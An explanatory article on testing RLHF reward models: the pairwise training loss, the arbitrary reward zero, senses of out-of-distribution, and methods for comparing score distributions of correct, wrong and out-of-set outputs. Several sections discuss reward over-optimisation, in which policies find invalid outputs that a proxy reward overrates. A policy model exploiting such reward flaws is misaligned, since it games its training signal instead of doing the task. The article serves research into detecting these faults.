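# Testing reward models on expected and out-of-distribution responses, and filtering what they cannot judge

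## What is a reward model, and when is a response outside its distribution?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to reflect the quality of the response. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model to give answers that people prefer. RLHF produces far more responses than people could grade, so a reward model trained on a limited set of human judgements scores them instead. Researchers call the language model that writes the responses the "policy".

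A reward model's scores are most reliable for responses that resemble its training data. These responses are in-distribution, and responses that differ from the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers use "OOD" in several senses, and a response can be OOD in one sense but in-distribution in another.

### Learning from pairs

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state (the model's internal representation of the text) into a single number. They then train the model on comparisons, each with a prompt, the response someone preferred (the chosen response) and the one they did not (the rejected response).

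Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected these comparisons for OpenAI's InstructGPT models by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The judgements are noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models matched the preferences of the labellers whose rankings they were trained on in 72.4% of cases, and those of other labellers in 69.6%.

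To turn comparisons into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The second form follows from dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)). The loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

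loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If the chosen response has a reward of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference is one minus the probability. The gradient is therefore more than four times as large for the wrongly ordered pair (0.82) as for the correctly ordered one (0.18).

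### Rewards have no natural zero

Adding 100 to both scores changes the rewards to 102.0 and 100.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss stay the same. This holds for any constant c, since (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so c can differ between prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences.

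A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that demonstrations written by their labellers averaged zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted them so that the untrained policy's responses averaged zero. Applying a single shift to all scores does not make them comparable across prompts. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a related problem, large swings in the scores during training, and adds a loss term that pulls scores towards zero. The basic loss has no such term and includes only responses in the training pairs, so it does not directly constrain the scores of any other responses.

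### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from its ordinary ones. The usual measure of that shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as one probability distribution moves away from another. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. It gives about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 5.9 for 1,000, so a large increase in sampling moves the distribution only modestly.

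Developers also use the reward to train the policy itself. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-reward responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting policy:

adjusted reward = r − β × log(new probability of the response / starting probability)

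With β = 0.05, a response that has become 20 times more probable than it was at the start loses 0.15 of its reward. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. They also prove that the arbitrary zero of the reward scale doesn't affect the best policy under this objective, because a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels out.

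The remaining use is judging finished text, either to filter training data or to compare versions of a model. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, chose among their fine-tuned models by reward on a validation set. The arbitrary zero can cause trouble here, because a rule such as "keep every response above 2" compares scores across prompts, and the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee that 2 means the same thing for every prompt.

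In all three uses the learned score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for a trusted measure that researchers call the gold reward. The gold reward may be human judgement, a known correct answer or a stronger model. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. This method lets researchers detect over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, without paying for human labels. However, it would miss any fault that the gold model and its proxies share.

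### Four meanings of out-of-distribution

**Outside a listed answer set.** Some prompts allow only a few answers, such as the letters A to D. These form the expected answer set, and any other response is out-of-set. Checking whether a response is in the set takes only a lookup and requires no knowledge of the reward model. Aouad and colleagues use a similar idea in their theory, where each prompt has an admissible set of candidate responses. They assume the policy can choose only from that set, although a real language model can produce responses outside it.

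An expected answer set contains wrong answers as well as right ones, unlike a list of correct answers. One part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of correct answers for prompts such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score all seven correct colours above every incorrect answer, and the gap in scores between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones.

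**Containing tokens that the training data does not support.** Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate how probable each token is in the reward model's training data, given the prompt and the preceding text. A response counts as unsupported if even one of its tokens has probability zero. They chose this strict rule because every later token builds on the unsupported one, and they expect errors in the score to accumulate. A trained network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the rule needs a cut-off. Under this definition, whether a response is OOD depends on the particular reward model's training data, so a response may be OOD for one reward model but not for another.

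A response can be called out-of-distribution because it is unlike the policy's typical samples, which is usually measured by KL divergence from the starting policy. Those typical samples match the reward model's training data only if the training comparisons came from the same policy. Ouyang and colleagues came close to that, since most of their comparisons used responses from their own fine-tuned models. But when a developer downloads a finished reward model, even the policy's most typical responses may be unlike the data it was trained on. Dai and colleagues object to the KL penalty on similar grounds, because it holds the policy near its starting point even in directions where the reward model's data would support going further.

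**From another domain or language.** More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was English. For a reward model trained on that data, a fluent Turkish answer to a Turkish question is out-of-distribution in this sense, even if it is what the policy normally writes for that prompt.

In the Turkish case, both the prompt and the response are unfamiliar, but sometimes only one is. Only the response is unfamiliar when an everyday question is answered with one word repeated 300 times, and only the prompt is when a question about a newly invented board game is answered in tidy paragraphs. Malik and colleagues found that training the reward model on different prompts from the policy was enough to markedly lower the policy's scores on standard tasks. The drop was even larger when the reward model and the policy were built from different language models.

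In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy on test data predicts the quality of a policy optimised against it, varying the test prompts and responses separately. As they reworded more of the prompts, accuracy became a steadily worse predictor for PPO, with a smaller effect for best-of-N. Taking the responses from the policy being optimised, instead of from other models, did not consistently improve the prediction. The other models were of similar size (7 billion parameters), so this result compares one model's ordinary responses with another's and is only weak evidence about very unusual responses.

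### Wrong, out-of-set and unfamiliar

Suppose a prompt asks which planet is largest, offers A) Mars, B) Jupiter, C) Venus and D) Saturn, and requests a single letter. Suppose also that the reward model's training pairs contained many four-option questions like this, and that the rejected responses included wrong letters and answers written out in words.

| Output | In the answer set? | Familiar to the reward model? |
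|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| A (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| "Jupiter" | No | Yes, as a rejected form |
| A row of exclamation marks | No | No |
| H, for a similar question with ten options | Yes | No |

The wrong letter A is not OOD in any of the four senses. If the reward model scores it above B, it has made an ordinary ranking error on familiar material, and the natural remedy is more or better comparisons of the same kind. "Jupiter" names the right planet but is out-of-set. The reward model has had a chance to learn to score such answers low, because training paired them with preferred letters. Training included no comparable pairs for the exclamation marks, so their score could be anything. A lookup rejects both "Jupiter" and the exclamation marks without distinguishing them, and it accepts the H, which is admissible but new to the reward model.

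### Two ways to test a reward model

Discriminative evaluation checks whether a reward model's scores separate good responses from bad ones in a fixed collection. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark RewardBench, which gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores the two independently, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of prompts for which the chosen response scores higher. Guessing yields 50%. Malik and colleagues made the task harder by including one correct response among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%.

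Such tests take little compute, can be repeated, and examine the reward model apart from any training run, but their result depends on which pairs are included. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines accuracy relative to a stated distribution of pairs, and warns that a benchmark figure can mislead when the policy's own outputs look different. Suppose that in the planet question the reward model gives the correct answer B a score of 2.8, the other three letters less than 1.5, and the invalid output E 9.0. It ranks B above every wrong letter, so its accuracy on those pairs is 100%, but best-of-N returns E whenever E is among the samples. A pair that included E would expose the fault, but whoever builds the test would have to anticipate that output.

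The alternative is to optimise against the reward model, by best-of-N or by training a policy, and then measure the gold reward of the resulting responses. This can find high-scoring responses that nobody thought to include in a test. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the procedure as expensive and noisy, and notes that its outcome may depend on the choice of algorithm, the computing budget and many other settings. If human approval supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation, the two can also share the same errors. Wen and colleagues add that a bad result does not show whether the reward model or the optimisation was at fault.

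A reward model's test score predicts the results of optimising against it less well when the optimisation is stronger. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome of optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies of different quality. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance. In their PPO runs, low benchmark scores identified poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and policy were well matched. They advise developers to take the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and retrain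 it in their own set-up instead of using the finished model.

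## How do you compare the rewards of expected and unexpected outputs?

In the planet question, testing only pairs of the four listed letters would not reveal that the reward model gives the invalid output E a high score. To find such a fault, an evaluator samples outputs from a policy and sorts them into correct answers, wrong answers from the expected set, and outputs outside that set. The evaluator then compares the three groups' score distributions. This is still discriminative evaluation, because nobody trains a policy against the reward model. Malik and colleagues favour looking at score distributions as well as accuracy, because other researchers have found reward models surprisingly brittle.

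### The procedure

1. Fix the prompts before scoring anything. Draw them from the kind of prompt the reward model will meet in use, and keep the same ones for every reward model under comparison. Multiple-choice questions suit the test because their answer sets are short.
2. Sample many outputs per prompt, first at the policy's normal temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Then draw more at a high temperature and from later checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. Training makes high-reward outputs more probable, so an invalid output that is too rare to sample at the start can be common in a later checkpoint. Record which setting produced each output.
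3. Label each output as correct, wrong but in-set, or out-of-set, without looking at the scores.
4. Score every output with the reward model, using the input format its developers specify.
5. Centre the scores within each prompt by subtracting a reference score, such as the mean score of that prompt's correct answers.
6. Plot the three groups as histograms on one horizontal axis. Scale each histogram to its own total, because 40 out-of-set outputs would be almost invisible beside 600 correct ones, and mark the individual outputs in the upper tail.

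If sampling still yields too few out-of-set outputs, an evaluator can score every token in the policy's vocabulary for short answers, or deliberately write abnormal responses for longer ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) contains instructions for writing them with a language model. The model receives an ordinary response and a type of failure, and rewrites the response to show that failure "while still looking like a natural model output". It then grades its rewrite against a checklist, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item, since an abnormal response can still be partly right. Responses made this way test only failures that someone thought of, and the requirement to look natural excludes outputs such as a row of exclamation marks. They also don't show how often the policy fails in those ways, so the evaluator should leave them out of any rate.

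Labelling is easiest when a program can extract the final answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a script that takes the last number from each response to a problem in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and compares it with the known solution. This gives two labels, correct and incorrect. The comparison here needs a third, for responses from which the script cannot extract a number. Matching outputs to the answer set is a separate problem that can introduce its own errors.

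A policy that replies with a bare letter produces only a few distinct strings, and a reward model gives identical replies to the same prompt identical scores. Six hundred correct samples for one prompt may all be the same string, in which case any spread in the pooled histogram comes from differences between prompts. For this reason, it helps to count distinct outputs as well as samples.

Reward models differ in the input format they require. In the typical design that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the linear layer takes its input from the final end-of-text marker. An evaluator who omits that marker, or arranges the prompt and response differently, is reading the score from a different place. *Reward Auditor* uses each developer's published default configuration if there is one, and the RewardBench settings otherwise. An odd input format could make a familiar response look unfamiliar,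 so it helps to check the format on ordinary responses before attributing a strange score to the reward model.

### Why the scores need centring

The pairwise loss allows the zero point to differ between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer 6, a wrong answer 4 and an out-of-set output 7 on one prompt, and −3, −5 and −2 on another. The out-of-set output scores 1 higher than the correct answer both times. But in a pooled histogram of the raw scores, the out-of-set scores (7 and −2) and the correct scores (6 and −3) appear to overlap almost completely. Subtracting each prompt's correct score puts both out-of-set outputs at +1 and both wrong answers at −2.

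A difference in raw scores can also come from the prompts rather than the responses. If a policy breaks the answer format mostly on long prompts, and the reward model gives every response to a long prompt a high score, the out-of-set group will look over-rewarded even if its responses score lower than the correct answer on every prompt.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) met the same problem in a safety setting in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They started with a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness and added a second score, computed from written rules such as "refusals should contain a short apology". Before any reinforcement learning, they checked the combined score on prompts that the model ought to refuse. Each prompt had four synthetic completions: an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals (judgemental, for example) and one containing the disallowed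 content. Because different prompts can have different base rewards, they subtracted the ideal refusal's reward from the rewards of the other three. A positive result means that a completion scored higher than the ideal refusal.

The centred histograms showed that the helpfulness reward model did not separate the three kinds of completion. With the rule-based score added, ideal refusals scored higher than flawed ones, and flawed ones higher than disallowed content. Mu and colleagues made this order visible by plotting the histograms by type of response. If flawed refusals and dangerous answers were grouped together as "not ideal", a developer could not see which of them the reward model scores higher, and would want to know.

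Subtracting only the ideal completion's score inflates every other completion's relative score when the ideal one scores unusually low. Subtracting the mean score of several correct answers is more stable. When the policy never answers a prompt correctly, the evaluator can score the known correct answer directly and subtract that score instead.

The mean of *all* outputs is a poor reference because it includes the outliers. If four in-set answers score 2, 2, 0 and 0 and an out-of-set output scores 46, the mean is 10, and subtracting it puts the correct answers at −8. Dividing by the prompt's standard deviation also hides how extreme an outlier is. In a sample of n values, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean. For eight outputs that limit is about 2.5, so raw scores of 46 and 4,600 would both end up below it.

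### What each measure can miss

Pairwise accuracy within the set is measured on pairs of a correct answer and a wrong in-set answer to the same prompt. It is the figure closest to an ordinary benchmark result, and it doesn't measure how the reward model scores out-of-set outputs.

Pairwise accuracy here is how often the reward model scores a correct answer above an out-of-set output. It will reveal a reward model that commonly prefers invalid outputs, but it ignores the size of the gap, so an out-of-set output that beats the correct answer by 0.1 counts the same as one that beats it by 100. Pairs of a wrong answer and an out-of-set output are harder to use because it is often unclear which should score higher. Mu and colleagues left such pairs out of their error rate, which is the share of comparisons with the ideal completion in which the other completion scores higher.

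AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores above a randomly chosen member of another, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For a single prompt, AUROC equals pairwise accuracy over all possible pairs, and it also ignores the size of the margins. Over many prompts the two measures can differ, because AUROC on pooled scores also compares outputs from different prompts. If the scores are uncentred, AUROC can therefore be low even for a reward model that correctly orders the outputs for every prompt.

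The share of out-of-set outputs with rewards above the median for correct answers is easy to explain to a non-specialist, but it doesn't measure how far above the median those rewards are.

Upper quantiles, such as the 95th or 99th percentile of each group, measure how high the tail reaches. They don't depend on how high the rewards beyond them are, so a fault in one output out of 500 doesn't show up in the 99th percentile. It does show up in the maximum, and best-of-N selects that output. But the maximum depends on a single output, which may have the wrong label. It also tends to grow with the number of samples, so comparing the maximum of 40 outputs with the maximum of 600 favours the larger group.

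Comparing mean rewards is common but misses most of what matters here. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots rewards for correct and incorrect answers on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, for three language models each, and uses a t-test to assess whether the mean rewards differ. This is a reasonable check that a reward carries information about correctness, but it can be misleading as a check for extreme scores.

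### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy writes a short explanation and then a letter. An evaluator samples 1,000 outputs for one prompt, of which 600 are correct, 360 are wrong but in-set, and 40 are out-of-set. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution.

| | Correct | Wrong, in-set | Out-of-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs | 600 | 360 | 40 |
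| Mean score | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share above the median correct answer | 50% | under 0.01% | 23% |
| 95th percentile | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Median of the highest score | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Expected number above 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.6 |

The difference between the scores of a random correct answer and a random wrong one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. It is positive 99.8% of the time, which is the in-set pairwise accuracy. For a correct answer and an out-of-set output, the mean difference is 1.5 and the standard deviation is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06, so the correct answer scores higher 77% of the time. If the evaluator had used only two labels and grouped the 40 invalid outputs with the 360 wrong answers, the accuracy would have been 97.5%, high enough that few people would have investigated further.

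The out-of-set mean also looks harmless. It is 1.5 below the mean of the correct answers, and a t-test on samples of this size would typically give a t-value of about 4.7. The evaluator would correctly conclude that out-of-set outputs score significantly lower on average.

The upper tail looks quite different. A score of 3 is 1.75 standard deviations above the out-of-set mean, so under a normal distribution we expect 4.0% of the out-of-set outputs, or 1.6 of the 40, to score higher. For the correct answers, a score of 3 is 4 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected number scoring higher is 0.02. Out-of-set outputs therefore make up 4% of the sample but about 99% of the outputs expected to score above 3. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is 1 − 0.96⁴⁰, or about 80%. Best-of-1,000 would return an out-of-set output more than nine times out of ten.

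How much harm this does depends on how many outputs the developer samples. In a batch of 16, the chance of an out-of-set output above 3 is only about 2.5%. Larger batches make things worse, and Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, give a formula that shows how fast. They consider a mixture of two normal distributions and note that the one with the larger variance dominates the upper tail, whatever the two means are. If n outputs come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their highest score is approximately

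μ + σ × [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))]

With the invented numbers, this gives about 3.5 for the 40 out-of-set outputs and 2.5 for the 600 correct ones. These are the most likely values of the maximum, so they are slightly lower than the medians in the table. With 10,000 samples, of which 400 are out-of-set and 6,000 are correct, the values are 5.2 and 2.8. Sampling ten times as many outputs widens the gap from about 1.0 to about 2.4.

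### Real score distributions

Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores that various reward models gave across the RewardBench data. Few of the distributions were normal, fewer were centred on zero, and none was both. Different prompts have different base rewards, so some of this irregularity may come from pooling scores across prompts rather than from how the models score responses.

Faria and Smith avoided that by looking at one prompt at a time. They took nine GSM8K problems, sampled 1,024 responses to each from a version of the open model Tülu 3, and scored them with the matching reward model. The scores for a prompt typically formed two peaks, which they fitted with two normal distributions of different means and widths. They saw the same pattern with all three reward models they used. They suspect the cause is pairwise training, which pushes preferred and non-preferred responses into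 separate clusters. A single mean and standard deviation would describe neither cluster well.

Pooled scores can also have the opposite problem and look more regular than the scores for individual prompts. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored responses with Nvidia's Nemotron reward model and split them by correctness. The pooled scores in both groups were roughly normally distributed, with a higher mean for correct answers. Scores for some individual prompts also looked normal, but one prompt had mostly high scores and a few far lower ones. To keep such outliers from distorting their estimates, Wan and colleagues replace any score below the predicted 1st percentile with the current mean. They leave high scores alone because their method looks for the best response. An evaluator who trimmed outliers on both sides, as is routine in some data analysis, would discard the outputs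 this test is meant to find.

The rewards of correct and wrong answers can also overlap far more than in the invented example. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* reports substantial overlap on GSM8K, where a fair number of correct responses scored below incorrect ones for the same prompt. To build test pairs, the paper matches a random correct response with the highest-scoring incorrect one and keeps the pair only if the correct response scores at least 2 higher. This filter keeps pairs on which the reward model and the answer key disagree out of that particular test set. It would invalidate an audit of the reward model, because every surviving pair is one the reward model gets right. The pairing is still useful without the filter. Comparing a random correct answer with the highest-scoring out-of-set output for the same prompt gives a pairwise accuracy that is sensitive to the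 upper tail of the out-of-set rewards.

The largest uncertainty is how quickly the tail of the out-of-set scores falls off. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a Lomax distribution, which has a heavy tail (one that falls off more slowly than an exponential). The normal draws spanned a range of less than 10, while the Lomax draws included values of around 400. If out-of-set scores had a tail like that, the invented example would badly understate the danger.

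*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that most empirical work treats reward scores as roughly normal, or at least light-tailed, and that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on in-distribution prompts. Its own experiments on heavy tails required artificially altering the reward signal. The observation about light tails is reassuring for ordinary use, but it covers only in-distribution prompts, so it has little bearing on out-of-set outputs.

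*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested the reward model Starling 7B-alpha on much less familiar sequences, 30,000 of them, each made of 1,024 random tokens. The scores had one peak and leaned slightly to the right. Two standard checks of the tail did not fully agree. The first, a probability plot, compares the observed scores with those expected from a reference distribution and gives a straight line if they match. Against an exponential distribution, the plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The second, the Hill estimator, uses the logarithms of the largest values and should settle at a steady level if the tail is heavy. Its result was consistent with a light tail. However, adding a constant to every score changes the Hill estimator's result. Because the zero point of rewards is arbitrary, the result depends partly on how the evaluator centred them.

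### Rare outputs and doubtful labels

Forty sequences are too few to establish the shape of a tail, since even 30,000 can leave it in doubt. With only 40 scores, the 99th percentile is nearly the same as the maximum. In the invented example, the evaluator has a 20% chance of seeing no out-of-set output above 3 and might then conclude that the reward model is sound. But seeing none in 40 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 7%.

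More sampling helps, but it takes many samples. To expect ten out-of-set outputs above 3, the evaluator would need 250 out-of-set outputs, which means 6,250 samples if 4% of samples are out-of-set. Raising the temperature produces out-of-set outputs more often but changes the mixture. At a high temperature, the policy may produce broken fragments that it would never write at its normal setting, while the out-of-set outputs that matter in deployment stay rare. Scores from each temperature and checkpoint therefore belong in separate histograms. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, because outputs for the same prompt tend to be similar, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent outputs.

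Confusing in-set and out-of-set outputs matters more than making the same number of other labelling mistakes, because the out-of-set group is small. Suppose the labelling script fails to recognise 1% of the 960 in-set outputs, perhaps because they end in "(B)" instead of "B". The out-of-set group then contains about ten valid answers alongside the 40 invalid ones, so a fifth of it is mislabelled. The opposite mistake can hide high rewards for invalid outputs. If the script labels two of the 40 invalid outputs as correct, the expected number of "correct" outputs scoring above 3 rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and a high-scoring invalid output may appear in the results as an excellent answer.

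Using a language model as the labeller does not solve the problem. Mu and colleagues had language models of four sizes judge simple yes-or-no statements about a completion, such as whether it contained an apology, and compared the results with 518 completions that the researchers had labelled by hand. Mean accuracy was 44% for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. Even with a 6% error rate, the mislabelled outputs would outnumber the whole out-of-set group in the example. Reading the 20 or 50 highest-scoring outputs by hand takes little time, and wrong labels on those outputs would change the conclusion most.

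### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the comparison and judge how much weight the tail can bear. For that, a report needs:

- the exact reward model, its input format and any changes to its default settings
- the source and number of the prompts, and the number of outputs from each policy, temperature and checkpoint, with deliberately written outputs listed separately
- the labelling rule, the size of each group, the number of distinct outputs in it, and the error rate found in a hand-checked sample
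- the reference score used for centring, and how many prompts had no correct answer among the samples
- the three histograms, for each sampling setting and for a few individual prompts as well as for all prompts together
- in-set and cross-border pairwise accuracy as separate figures, never only their average
- the share of out-of-set outputs above the median correct answer, the upper quantiles and the maximum of each group, with intervals where the sample allows them
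- the full text of the highest-scoring outputs, with their labels and raw scores

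## Why can an unseen response get an extreme reward?

The pairwise loss does not determine the scores of unfamiliar responses, so something else must. Researchers have proved part of the explanation and measured part of it on a few reward models, but the rest is conjecture. Unfamiliar responses do not always get extreme scores, since reward models sometimes become less confident on very garbled text.

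### The training pairs set no limit

In the planet question, the reward model could give a row of exclamation marks −1,000 or 1,000 without changing the loss on any training pair. A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update that separates B from A can also move the score of the exclamation marks, and the loss has no term to correct that change. If the reward model were instead a table with one entry per response, training would leave the entry for the exclamation marks at its starting value.

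Comparing a response only once can give a worse estimate of its reward than not comparing it at all. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, analyse three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Their dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response wins each comparison with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. It wins about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons with the second response, so the best-fitting difference between their scores is log(731/269), or about 1.0, which matches the true difference.

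The third response has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the loss on that pair is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is its lead over the first response in learned reward. The loss is 0.31 for a lead of 1, 0.007 for a lead of 5 and 0.00005 for a lead of 10. A larger lead always fits the data better, so the best-fitting lead is infinite. A policy that maximised the learned reward would always give the third response, whose true reward is 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression has this problem whenever a distinction has no counterexamples in the data.

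Zhu and colleagues prove that a larger dataset doesn't rule this out. For any number of comparisons n, they construct a three-response problem in which each comparison has a 1/n chance of involving the third response. With probability at least 0.09, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has a true reward at least 1 below the best available. The 0.09 is close to the chance of exactly one such comparison (0.37) times the chance that it favours the worse response (0.27). By a standard theorem, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as data accumulate, but the theorem assumes a fixed mix of comparisons, and here the third response becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

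In a related result, Fluri and co-authors show that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gold reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Suppose an output makes up one in a million training responses and its score is 100 too high. This adds only 0.0001 to the average error, but a policy that maximised the learned reward might give that output every time.

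The infinite scores in Zhu and colleagues' proofs require training until the loss can't fall any further, but developers usually stop much earlier. In a table of scores, each extra unit of lead takes about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before. Zhu and colleagues prove that after a single step from equal scores, the differences between scores are proportional to the differences in wins minus losses. In their example, wins minus losses are about 461 for the first response, −462 for the second and 1 for the third, so the first response correctly gets the highest score even when the third has won its only comparison.

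They also trained neural reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With ordinary training, the reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and policies trained on their rewards over-optimised within a few thousand steps. When they gradually moved the training labels towards each reward model's own predictions, which weakens the pressure to keep widening the gap between two responses' rewards, the gold reward kept rising. This fits their explanation, but the softer labels affected common comparisons as well as rare ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

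### The length of the hidden state

A reward model's linear layer multiplies the final hidden state h by a list of weights W and adds up the results. The reward is therefore

r = ‖W‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ‖W‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. At a fixed angle, doubling the length of the hidden state doubles the score.

Beyond this algebra, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that too much spread in ‖h‖ is a major cause of over-optimisation. They use "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model keeps improving on familiar data while it stalls or gets worse on new prompts or responses.

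Hong and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that ‖W‖ stayed close to its initial value of about 1 during training, across four runs for each of four language models. Training therefore has to reduce the loss by enlarging the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, or by aligning it more closely with W. In the two models they tracked, the average size of this difference grew throughout training. The sizes also became more spread out, with a tail of unusually large differences.

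Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds a penalty to the pairwise loss. For a batch of n pairs, and therefore 2n scores,

penalty = [(sum of all 2n scores) / 2n]²

total loss = pairwise loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is the square of the batch's mean score. Scores of 5, 3, −1 and −3 have a mean of 1, so the penalty is 1.

Hong and colleagues say that this penalises outliers, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's score. However, differentiating the formula gives every score in the batch the same gradient, which is the batch mean divided by n. Scores of 100, −100, 3 and −3 have a mean of zero, so they incur no penalty. Penalising the average of the squared scores would give a gradient proportional to each score. The formula mostly sets the zero point, which the pairwise loss leaves arbitrary, and it affects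 a lone outlier only through the mean.

The penalty helped in a controlled test. Hong and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard to label 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models, then trained reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the labeled pairs. They tested the trained models on four other language models' responses to new prompts, and measured agreement with ArmoRM's ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The penalty raised τ for all four base models, by 0.0007 to 0.024.

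Two other losses test the hypothesis more directly, and their results conflict. One pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down separately, which should increase the spread. As the hypothesis predicts, it did worse than the ordinary loss for every base model and on every test set. The other divides the difference between two scores by their combined size, so making both larger does not reduce the loss. Under the hypothesis, this should have helped, but it gave the worst results. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of the hidden state contains useful information and that removing its influence entirely goes too far.

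The measured differences in the hidden state's length, ‖h‖, are also small. In the plots, ‖h‖ runs from about 174 to 186 for a Qwen model and from 90.75 to 92.75 for a Llama model, across the training data and all four test sets. If ‖W‖ is 1 and ‖h‖ is 180, a response with a score of 3 has a cosine of 0.017 between W and h. Increasing ‖h‖ to 186 raises the score only to 3.1, whereas turning h about one degree toward W can raise it to 6. In these models, an extreme score is more likely to come from the hidden state's direction than from its length. However, these responses came from ordinary language models, and stranger text could produce longer hidden states.

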